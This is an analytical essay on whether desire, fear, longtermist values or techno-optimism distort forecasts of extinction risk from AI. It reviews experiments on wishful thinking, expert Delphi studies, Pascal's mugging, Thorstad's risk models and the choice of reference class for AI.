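Later experiments found a similar difference for a real contest. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues assigned students to one of two basketball teams by tossing a coin and promised them a candy bar if their team won. The students watched footage of a close game up to the last ten seconds. When asked which team would win, 75.4% named their own, but only 48.9% did when asked which team was *more likely* to win. Park and colleagues suggest that people think a prediction leaves room for a hunch, while a judgment of likelihood requires assessing the evidence.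 An interviewer who asks whether AI will end in catastrophe may therefore get more wishful answers than one who asks how likely it is.

The seven studies of natural events don't rule out an effect of desire on probability estimates. In two of them, darts team members rated their own side's chance of winning 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. But offering people a lottery ticket if the Dow Jones index moved by 20 points, or if it didn't, had no effect on their forecasts. In another study, people stood to win $15 if one of two competitors won a contest. This made them more optimistic about that competitor only if they had first seen the result of an opening round, perhaps because they could use it to justify their hopes. AI forecasters have plenty of evidence they could use in this way, since almost any new result can support more than one view of where AI is heading.

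### Football, elections and electric shocks

A prize of a dollar or a candy bar may be too small to distort judgement much. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) therefore studied American football fans, who already cared a great deal about who won, and asked them to predict the results of every game in the 17-week 2008 season. The fans saw the results each week and could earn money for accuracy. The 386 who completed at least 14 weeks predicted that their favourite team would win 69% of its games, but these teams won only half. After Massey and colleagues allowed for bookmakers' forecasts, the quality of the teams and how well the fans knew the teams, fans were still 16 percentage points more likely to predict a win for their favourite.

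The bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks. The fans got better at predicting which games their favourite team would win and which it would lose, but they remained too hopeful overall. This is discouraging for AI, where forecasters may wait decades to find out whether they were right.

The fans weren't randomly assigned to teams, so the study can't fully rule out other explanations. Fans predicted more wins in weeks when they said they wanted a win more, but they rated their desire after making their predictions. Some may have wanted a win more because they already expected their team to win.

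Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) studied how people respond to new evidence in *The Heart Trumps the Head*. Before the 2016 US election, they asked 900 Americans whom they wanted and whom they expected to win, and analysed the answers of 811. Of these, 314 wanted Donald Trump to win but expected Hillary Clinton to. Participants then read about polls pointing to a victory for one candidate, chosen at random, and gave their expectations again on a 100-point scale.

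People moved further towards the evidence when it favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it matched what they had expected. Among those who weren't very confident at the start, the median movement was 3.1 points for welcome polls and 0.7 for unwelcome ones. The two imaginary researchers who each dismissed two unwelcome experiments showed the same asymmetry. However, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned the polls but not the preferences, so some Trump supporters may have had other reasons for distrusting polls that favoured Clinton.

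*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) tested how fear of an outcome affects judgment, whereas most earlier laboratory studies had offered people something to hope for. Across five experiments, 1,714 people had to identify patterns, for example by saying whether a striped patch tilted left or right. One kind of pattern carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or a loss of money. People's answers didn't affect whether this happened, and they could earn a reward for answering correctly. In the first four experiments, they correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns but only 69.8% of the threatening ones, seemingly because they had persuaded themselves that they hadn't seen the threat.

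Engelmann and colleagues model this as a trade-off between feeling better and being right. In their model, anxiety reduces a person's belief that the threat is real by

σqZ/(M + 2λ).

Here σ is how anxious the person tends to be, q is the chance that the threatening pattern leads to harm, and Z is how bad the harm would be. M is the reward for accuracy. λ is how hard it is to deceive oneself, and it is lower when the evidence is ambiguous. For AI, this suggests a large bias towards reassurance, because extinction would be extremely bad, the evidence is ambiguous and few people are rewarded for an accurate p(doom).

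The experiments supported only part of the model. People showed more bias when the patterns were harder to read, but raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made them more anxious without clearly increasing the bias. We therefore can't assume that the fear of extinction distorts judgement far more than the fear of losing £5. Rewards for accuracy made no difference in the first three experiments, even when the larger reward was up to 200 times the smaller one. They helped in the fourth, where participants had time to count coloured dots, but only for those who worked harder and became more accurate. Paying people for accurate AI forecasts may also do little unless extra effort gets them better evidence.

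In the fifth experiment, which compared losses with gains, people again showed wishful thinking about losses but were pessimistic about gains. If the same holds for AI, people may find it easier to convince themselves that it won't cause extinction than that it will cure ageing. But these participants were judging patterns they had just seen, with the outcome only seconds away, which is very different from forecasting the next 50 years.

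### When fear makes the worst seem likely

Fearing an outcome can also raise its forecast. Someone waiting for exam results may expect a bad mark so that it will hurt less if it comes. Krizan and Windschitl call this bracing for loss, and note that people may also avoid sounding hopeful because they don't want to tempt fate. Bracing could affect forecasts of losing one's job to AI, but it makes less sense for extinction, since nobody would be left to feel disappointed.

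In four studies, Vosgerau (2010), *How prevalent is wishful thinking*, found instead that people judged both desirable and undesirable events more likely than similar events they had no stake in. People apparently mistook the arousal of having a stake for a sign that the event was likely. Soccer fans in one of the studies showed both optimism and pessimism. Someone who cares intensely about AI might therefore overestimate the chances of both extinction and utopia, and someone who finds the subject dull might underestimate both.

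To test whether wanting or fearing an outcome shifts its forecast, researchers could define three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and ask a separate group about each. Suppose the average answers are 20% for catastrophe, 60% for enormous benefits without catastrophe, and 40% for neither. These add up to 120%, so at least one is too high. Vosgerau's account predicts that the excess will be in the first two. Asking one group all three questions would hide the excess, because most people would adjust their answers to add up to 100%.

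Third, people may make gloomier forecasts when too much optimism would do more harm than too much pessimism. Park and colleagues mention several studies that suggest this. People who do this may be treating caution as a reason to change the probability, which separationists think is a mistake.

We therefore can't tell from someone's fear of AI whether it has raised or lowered their estimate of the danger. Fear may lower the estimate if they avoid thinking about the danger, or raise it if they prepare for the worst or imagine the danger so vividly that it seems likely.

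### Experts on their own technologies

Expertise may protect people from these biases. Some of the best evidence comes from Delphi studies, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. In *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future*, Kauffeld, Tartler and colleagues (2022) asked 460 experts over four rounds how desirable and how probable 35 scenarios were. The experts expected better technology and more flexible work, but they also expected remote teams to find it harder to stay close, so they weren't simply predicting what they wanted.

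*Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies. Experts gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted, and lower ones to developments they didn't want, than to those they felt neutral about. The differences shrank over the rounds but didn't always disappear. Feedback from other experts is unlikely to correct a wish they all share, and Ecken and colleagues warn that the bias may harm decisions most when a whole panel wants the same thing. They also propose a way to measure the bias after a study is finished.

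This evidence is weaker than experimental evidence, because the experts' preferences were their own rather than assigned. They may have come to like developments they already thought inevitable. A desirable technology also attracts investors and customers, which makes it more likely to succeed. An expert who rates it more probable for that reason is using desirability as evidence of what other people will do.

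Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, compared experts' answers in German and Austrian Delphi studies from the 1990s. The more highly experts rated their own knowledge of a technology, the more optimistic they were about it, and top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. Tichy attributes this partly to their involvement in the technology and partly to their underestimating how hard it would be to put into practice and to spread. Only the first explanation suggests wishful thinking, since an engineer who doesn't want a technology to succeed could still underestimate those difficulties by knowing too little about its potential buyers.

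Optimism can also spread from one person to another. In two laboratory experiments, Seybert and Bloomfield found that when people bet heavily on what they wanted, others overestimated how good their information was. As a result, trading made wishful thinking worse. An investor who buys AI shares partly because he wants an AI boom could mislead others in the same way if they assume he knows something they don't.

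### Tests on AI forecasts

Some people suspect that AI forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them. Anyone who hopes that superintelligence will end ageing has a reason to want it before they die. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called this pattern the Maes–Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested it on 95 dated predictions going back to 1950. If the law were true and everyone expected to live to 80, 30-year-olds would tend to predict AI in about 50 years and 70-year-olds in about ten. Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions did not cluster around the end of the forecaster's expected life. More than a third put AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever the forecaster was writing.

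This counts against one specific account of wishful thinking. Desire may still have had an effect, because people eager for AI could all have chosen dates ten years too early without producing any cluster. The predictions are now mainly of historical interest, since they predate almost all of the progress behind today's AI.

Differences between groups of researchers are just as hard to interpret. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys from 2012 and 2013, in which the median participant at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, while the median among the most-cited AI researchers was 2050. Enthusiasm may have led the conference participants to give earlier dates, but people who already expect such AI soon also have more reason to attend. If enthusiasm had made researchers' forecasts too early,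 we might expect their dates to move later as the years passed. But between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

None of this work provides causal evidence about AI forecasts. The experiments on desire and fear used cards, football and electric shocks rather than AI, and no study of AI forecasters randomly varied what the forecasters wanted, so we can only extrapolate from those experiments to AI forecasts.

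Those results give some reason to expect bias in AI forecasts. Desire and fear have had the most effect where evidence was ambiguous or people had to guess, and AI forecasters often face both conditions. They also get slow feedback, although faster feedback might not remove the bias, since football fans stayed too hopeful even when they got feedback every week. Asking for probabilities should reduce the bias, but someone with no firm basis for choosing between 1% and 10% may still be guessing.

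It is less clear how such a bias could explain why some people worry about AI risk and others don't. Nearly everyone on both sides wants humanity to survive, so wishful thinking would make both sides underestimate the risk. To explain their disagreement, we would need to find something they want or fear to different degrees, such as AI's benefits or being proved wrong.

The effects in these experiments also look too small to explain the whole gap. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, which makes the concerned group's odds about 200 times as high. If desire accounted for a factor of 2.26, as it did for yes-or-no predictions about cards, removing it would still leave them about 90 times as high. The effect could be larger for AI, since people may want a particular outcome from it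 far more than they want a dollar, but anyone using wishful thinking to debunk these forecasts would need evidence that it is.

Researchers could collect some of this evidence fairly cheaply. They could show forecasters the same report on an AI model and ask for the probability that its successor will pass a difficult test within a year. A coin toss would determine whether a charity chosen by each forecaster received $1,000 if the model passed or if it failed. If forecasters whose charity would gain from a pass gave higher probabilities than the others, the difference would show how much a modest preference for an outcome affects a short-range AI forecast.

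## Whether longtermism inflates small probabilities of extinction

Critics of longtermism think that valuing the far future raises people's estimates of the probability of extinction, whereas wishful thinking should lower them. If the future is valuable enough, any probability above zero justifies trying to prevent extinction. Critics say longtermists therefore have no reason to check whether the probability is one in ten or one in a billion, and some reason to round it up.

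The argument explains why longtermists might be careless about the probability of extinction better than it explains why they would exaggerate it. Someone who thinks a one-in-a-billion chance is enough to justify action doesn't need a higher number to convince herself, and a careless estimate could be too low as easily as too high. To explain why estimates would be too high, critics have to add that she wants to persuade people who don't share her values, or that she lets the size of the stakes raise her probability estimate and so counts the stakes twice.

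### The arithmetic of future lives

Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk supplies the usual numbers. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million would then save, on average,

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸,

or 100 million lives. Bostrom's larger estimate, which assumes that our descendants settle other star systems and run minds on computers, is 10⁵² lives. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, still uses this figure to explain the case for reducing existential risk.

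Suppose a programme would halve the risk of extinction from AI. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the programme saves 5 × 10⁵⁰ lives on average if the risk is one in ten, and 5 × 10⁴² if it is one in a billion. Either number is far more than a malaria charity could save, so knowing which risk is correct would not change someone's choice between the programme and the charity.

A longtermist with a limited budget must choose between working on AI and working on other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. If the risk from AI is one in a billion and the risk from pandemics is one in a thousand, she should probably work on pandemics. This gives her a good reason to compare the risks, but less reason to look for an error that makes all of them ten times too high, because it wouldn't change their order.

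### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky called an extreme version of this reasoning "Pascal's mugging". EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes his original story, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the idea into a dialogue with the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who had argued that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

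Bostrom's mugger has forgotten his gun. He asks for Pascal's wallet anyway, and promises to repay him tomorrow with magic. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger therefore offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. On average, Pascal gains

1,000 quadrillion/10 quadrillion = 100 happy days

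for the price of one, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal's probability estimate is extremely low and not exaggerated, so any mistake he makes is in how he uses it. The story is therefore an objection to maximising expected value when there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Without changing any forecast, someone could respond by ignoring very small probabilities, or by denying that a quadrillion happy days are a quadrillion times as good as one.

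Pascal also gives a better answer earlier in the dialogue. When the mugger offers to return 2,000 times the money, Pascal replies that this is much less likely than a tenfold return. If he had kept lowering his credence at least as fast as the promises grew, no promise would have been large enough to persuade him. A sceptic can similarly treat a future with 10⁵² lives as far less likely than one with 10¹⁶. This is harder when the promise doesn't involve magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks for a pint, citing plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that everyday actions will affect it.

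### Probabilities without a method

Other critics object to the probabilities themselves. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can point to similar events in the past, but nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough. She can derive the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they estimate how often large asteroid impacts happen from the frequency of small ones, but nobody has such a theory of AI. Or she can rely on her own judgement, which they regard as guessing.

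Their main evidence is that the guesses differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, but a quarter gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

A good record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that she never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. With the logarithmic score, a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster is worse. The same method gives an infinite penalty to anyone who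 assigns zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the high end of her range.

This incentive would affect forecasters whatever their values. So would most of the other causes of inflation that Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, such as belonging to a community where a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. They compare longtermist reasoning to Pascal's wager and blame that reasoning for the conviction that AI risk should be society's top priority, which is different from a high estimate of the risk.

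The essay deliberately leaves out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because it places the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for governments, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high. The essay also asserts that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As one reader objected in a comment, this is hard to reconcile with its view that nobody can forecast such things.

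Policymakers may have to use poor estimates because they have nothing better. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings about the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Governments face a similar decision about AI, since doing nothing is also a choice.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more detailed case in a series of blog posts called "Exaggerating the risks". He examines published estimates individually, starting with Toby Ord's for climate change, and argues that some are too high by orders of magnitude and rest on very little evidence. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) examines Ord's estimate for biological risks. Thorstad also criticizes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which concern shifts from dangers that scientists can study closely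 to ones that are hard to check. His method is better than general suspicion of longtermists because it can find errors in particular estimates. But showing that an estimate is too high doesn't establish whether longtermism, poor evidence or an ordinary mistake caused the error.

### From 2% to one in 30 million

People find it hard to express small probabilities, whatever their values. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, gave an example in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). The Institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely extinction was by 2100. It then showed the same people the known probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events and asked again.

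| Cause of extinction | First median | Median after seeing the examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times lower |
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times lower |

The examples contained no information about AI, and there is no reason to think they changed anyone's values. The first answers may have been too high because people who think something is very unlikely often say "1%" or "2%" without considering anything lower. But the second answers aren't necessarily better. When the Institute removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. One in 15 million is also hard to believe as the chance of extinction from *any* cause, since it is far below Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets alone.

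Examples can also raise an estimate. Rodriguez first guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies of a bee or wasp sting. After Karger told her that about one in 300,000 dies from lightning, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of around one in 50,000. Early results from another experiment suggest that some ways of asking about rare events produce more accurate answers. As of 2024, the Institute hadn't tried giving experts or superforecasters such examples before asking about extinction.

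Few members of the public are likely to be committed longtermists, yet their first estimate for AI was between those of the superforecasters and the AI experts. People can therefore arrive at an estimate of a few percent without being longtermists. But the experiment also casts doubt on those estimates, because experts might have given much lower numbers if the Institute had asked them differently.

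The difference matters most to people who aren't longtermists. With eight billion people alive, a 2% risk of extinction means 160 million deaths on average, while a risk of one in 30 million means about 270. Someone who counts only existing people should therefore treat these as very different problems. A longtermist who counts 10¹⁶ future lives would think either risk worth a great deal of effort, since even the smaller means losing more than 300 million lives on average.

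### Replies from the worried

Most people who worry about AI don't think the risk is tiny. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration ended with a median of 20%, and even the sceptics' 0.12% is more than a trillion times Pascal's credence in the mugger. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström rejects arguments like Pascal's wager and puts the risk from AI over the next century near 10%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

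The reply that the probability of extinction is large is a good answer to the mugging objection but a poor one to the charge of inflation. If critics say that longtermism has turned a probability of one in a million into 10%, longtermists can't cite the 10% in their defense, because that estimate is what the critics dispute.

Ord's estimates are better evidence. In 2020 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million for asteroids and comets, one in 1,000 for nuclear war and one in ten for unaligned AI. *The Precipice* says the numbers are meant to show only the right order of magnitude, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes. Even so, his estimate for AI is 100,000 times his estimate for asteroids. Extinction is equally bad whatever causes it, so if its badness inflated every estimate by a similar factor, the asteroid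 estimate should be high too.

But Ord had much less freedom with natural risks. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports his argument that humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, which would be very unlikely if natural risks were as high as 1% per century. The chance of surviving that long would be

0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002,

or about two in a billion. At Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 per century for all natural risks, it would be 82%. No such record limits estimates for AI. His figures therefore count against inflation that affects every risk equally, but a bias that works only where evidence is thin could produce the same pattern.

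The 2022 tournament gives critics some indirect support. Experts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, six times the superforecasters' 1%. They put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 20%, only about twice the superforecasters' 9%. Longtermism treats extinction as far worse than a catastrophe people recover from, so we would expect this pattern if longtermist values had inflated the experts' forecasts. However, extinction also requires more things to go wrong, and small disagreements about each step could multiply into a large one. A study could separate these explanations by measuring forecasters' values and checking whether longtermist experts show the pattern more than other experts.

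Many people who worry about AI don't appeal to future generations. In the interview *David Thorstad*, Thorstad tells Pierson and Gibert that newer arguments for worrying about AI may not require longtermism, though he doesn't think existential risk is very high. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic policies. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that gives less weight to benefits further in the future. In one version of the model, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid even small extinction risks. People with these views could still exaggerate the probability of extinction, but not because of the 10⁵² future lives.

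### Which probabilities are tiny

Even if p(doom) is high, a donation may have only a tiny chance of making a difference. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on preventing an existential catastrophe. The public health spending provides about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. On the published version's cautious assumptions, spending the money on prevention reduces the chance of catastrophe by only two in 100 trillion.

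If the money does prevent a catastrophe, the benefit lasts until some later event cancels it, such as another catastrophe that ends civilisation. Thornley argues in *Summary* that if humanity settles other star systems, the longtermist donation does more good as long as the chance of such an event is below 0.0135% per year, or about 1.3% per century. If humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, the chance must be below about one in 83 million per year, and Thornley thinks it is probably higher than that for a civilisation confined to one planet. Less cautious assumptions about the size of the future and the effect of the donation raise this limit to 0.6% per year.

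Uncertainty between these possibilities favours longtermism, but only because of some very unlikely futures. Suppose a donor thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that humanity will expand through space in the way Tarsney's model describes. She thinks that if it does, there is a one in 1,000 chance that later risks will be extremely low and a one in a million chance that each star will support at least 10²⁵ lives. The longtermist donation is then worth over 100 billion times as much as the public health donation. But if the last two possibilities are independent, the scenario behind this result has only a one in a trillion chance of happening.

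An EA Forum post compares working on existential risk to voting, which also has a small chance of changing the result but doesn't seem like a Pascal's mugging. The comparison works for small contributions to a large effort, because a million donations might together have a good chance of preventing a catastrophe. It doesn't work for the one-in-a-trillion future, which would be just as speculative however many people donated.

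Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) argues that an action can be worth taking, even for someone who distrusts expected value, if it raises the chance of an astronomically good future by well over one in a billion. The argument relies on our already being very uncertain about how good the world will be, and it no longer applies at 10⁻³⁰. Estimates of how much $1 million can reduce extinction risk fall on both sides of one in a billion. The cautious estimate is two in 100 trillion, but another estimate cited in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* implies one in 10 million. Whether a donor is gambling on a tiny probability therefore depends on a forecast of how much a donation can reduce the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't provide.

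### When a higher estimate weakens the case

Exaggerating the risk may not even help longtermists. Thorstad shows why in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model in which each century of human life has the same value v and each century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the future is worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

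The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk of extinction is 20% per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the rest of the future, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

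fr × v/r = fv.

Halving the risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a risk of 20% adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, where v is the value of a century of human life. Halving a risk of 2% adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth 50v. Both gains are worth 0.5v, or half a century of human life. If the reduction is instead a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth a tenth as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%.

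Thorstad finds that if later centuries are more valuable than this one, the case for reducing risk is stronger, but pessimism about the level of risk weakens that case even more sharply. If value grows with the square of time, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of this century when the risk is 20% per century, and 49,950 times when it is 0.2%.

A high estimate of extinction risk helps the longtermist case only if the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. The table shows the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and then falls.

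| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will probably be even more powerful. He considers the hope that humanity will become wiser too vague to justify expecting risk to fall so much.

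Thorstad doesn't discuss the most important possibility here, that AI itself could end the danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, argues that superintelligence may be a danger humanity faces only once, and that a benign superintelligence might then protect us from other threats. If all the danger falls in this century, reducing it by a tenth is worth twice as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 10%. A longtermist who believes it does therefore has a motive to overestimate AI risk.

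Having that motive doesn't show that she has acted on it. She also has a reason to get the number right, because acting on a wrong one would waste a great deal of her effort. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk this century, so doubts about that risk could make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes.

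Critics who suspect longtermists of bias should also examine longtermist forecasts of what happens after AI. If extinction risk is 20% in each of two dangerous centuries, lowering the assumed risk in later centuries from 1% to 0.01% per century makes the same work on reducing risk today a hundred times as valuable. No change to the estimate for this century could increase its value as much, and there is even less evidence about how safe the world will be after superintelligence than about whether we will survive its arrival.

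## Whether technological optimism is a base rate or a value

Critics suspect longtermists of letting their values raise their estimates of extinction risk. Technology enthusiasts face the opposite suspicion, that they think the risk is low because they love progress. Many of them reply that they are only following the historical evidence. They argue that new technologies have usually done far more good than harm, so AI probably will too. This is an argument from a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way. It depends on the reference class, the set of past cases someone counts as similar.

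### Three things called optimism

"Optimism" about technology can mean a forecast that it will turn out well, a belief that growth and progress are good, or a resolve to make it go well. People can have one of these without the others. An engineer may keep working on a new battery that she expects to fail, and a monk may expect machines to make everyone rich but think that would be bad.

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, calls optimism a stance, meaning a set of beliefs and attitudes that someone stays committed to over time. In his analysis, techno-optimists think technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. To defend this they need four premises:

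- **Facts:** what the world is or will be like.
- **Values:** which criteria to judge it by.
- **Evaluation:** by those criteria, good prevails over bad.
- **Technology:** technology plays a key role in making this so.

Evidence bears directly on the facts and technology premises, but not on the values premise.

Danaher thinks that improvement isn't enough for optimism, because a miserable world would still be miserable if everyone got an extra ice cream each week. Königs replies that techno-optimists need only believe that technology makes the world better. On either definition, an optimist can have a high p(doom). For example, Danaher's moderate optimist thinks only that good is more likely than not to prevail, which is compatible with a 30% chance of extinction.

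Danaher rejects strong techno-optimism, partly because nobody can reliably predict technology more than a few years ahead, which he notes counts equally against confident pessimism. He defends a modest version based on resolve, which holds that people who believe they can build good institutions together are more likely to try, and therefore to succeed. Like a runner's desire to win, which makes her train harder, this optimism can justify a higher forecast, but only by as much as the extra effort improves the chances. Confidence that makes people prepare less should lower the forecast.

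### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) contains all three kinds of optimism: a forecast ("the future is bright"), a value judgment ("growth is progress") and an expression of resolve ("We have the will"). Andreessen also says he believes in "leaps into the unknown", which is an attitude to risk.

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen often moves between empirical and moral claims without saying so. He writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", which is an empirical claim, and then calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", which is a moral one. Someone could accept the empirical claim and still support a delay if they expected it to prevent more deaths than it caused.

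Andreessen also quotes the physicist David Deutsch's remark that we have a "duty to be optimistic" because the future is open. This makes sense as a call to action, but nobody can have a duty to expect a particular outcome, and an open future could also go badly. Elsewhere Andreessen writes that people "will always be the masters of technology", which is the claim that those worried about AI doubt.

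His evidence includes a list of problems that technology solved, such as darkness with electric lighting and pandemics with vaccines. He concludes that more technology can solve any material problem. But we can't work out how often technology succeeds from a list of successes, just as we can't judge a surgeon by meeting only the patients who recovered.

### The argument from past technologies

A better argument uses measures that include technology's failures. Danaher describes the case made by Steven Pinker and others that life expectancy, child mortality, poverty and infectious disease have all improved greatly over the past 250 to 300 years. These figures already include people killed by new weapons, factories and cars, so on these measures the benefits of technology and the institutions around it have been larger than technology's harms.

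Many alarms about particular technologies also proved excessive. In the 1970s, biologists feared that genetically altered bacteria might escape from laboratories and cause epidemics. They paused some experiments, agreed on safety rules, and later relaxed many of the rules when no such epidemic came. Countermeasures have often followed new dangers, as LeCun argues, and institutions have had time to adapt. Cars, for example, led to driving tests, traffic laws and seat belts.

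In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society, but gradually. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades because new AI methods, the products that use them and people's adoption of those products each advance on their own timescale. They present "normal" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. The prescription is that people should keep control of AI as a tool, which they think requires no drastic policies.

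Past alarms are hard to score because an alarm that leads to successful precautions will look excessive afterwards. Suppose no disaster followed 80 of 100 alarms, but in 30 of those 80 cases this was because precautions prevented one. The danger was then real in 50 cases, although only 20 ended in disaster. Such a record supports optimism about institutions, but it is no reason to ignore the next alarm, since the institutions succeeded partly by listening to earlier ones.

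Even a perfect record supports less confidence than it may seem to. Under a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed, if none of *n* similar cases ended in disaster, the chance that the next one will is

1/(n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that, before seeing any cases, we thought every possible rate of disaster equally likely. If we count 100 past technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, the chance that the next one will is about 1%, which is high enough to justify many precautions. If we count 10,000 inventions in the same historical record, the chance is about 0.01%, so the estimate depends on what we count as a case.

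### Choosing the reference class

It depends even more on which cases we think resemble AI.

| Reference class | What happened | How AI is similar | How AI may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer technologies, such as cars and phones | Most failures were local, and makers and regulators could correct them | Companies sell it and want satisfied customers | Some failures may be impossible to correct |
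| Weapons, such as guns and nuclear bombs | Defences sometimes came late or never, but humanity survived | Rivals race to build it and can use it to do harm | A bomb can't make plans of its own |
| More capable species | People wiped out many large mammals | It may be able to outthink those who were there before it | People design and train it |

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of reference classes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they reject three that forecasters have used for AI catastrophes: animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Their own forecast relies on past technological revolutions, which is consistent with their scepticism because they take only qualitative lessons from them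 and don't give probabilities. Still, a past technology such as electricity is a good guide to AI only if AI won't become an agent that can resist its makers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea, so they have already rejected the main reason for choosing a more alarming reference class.

Their opponents dispute this. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back its progress, and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call their worldview "almost tautological", but add that contradictory worldviews can each seem that way to the people who hold them.

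A forecaster who is unsure can use several classes at once. Suppose she gives consumer technologies a weight of 70% and a risk of extinction of 0.01%, weapons a weight of 25% and a risk of 1%, and more capable species a weight of 5% and a risk of 50%. Her overall estimate is

0.7 × 0.01% + 0.25 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 2.8%.

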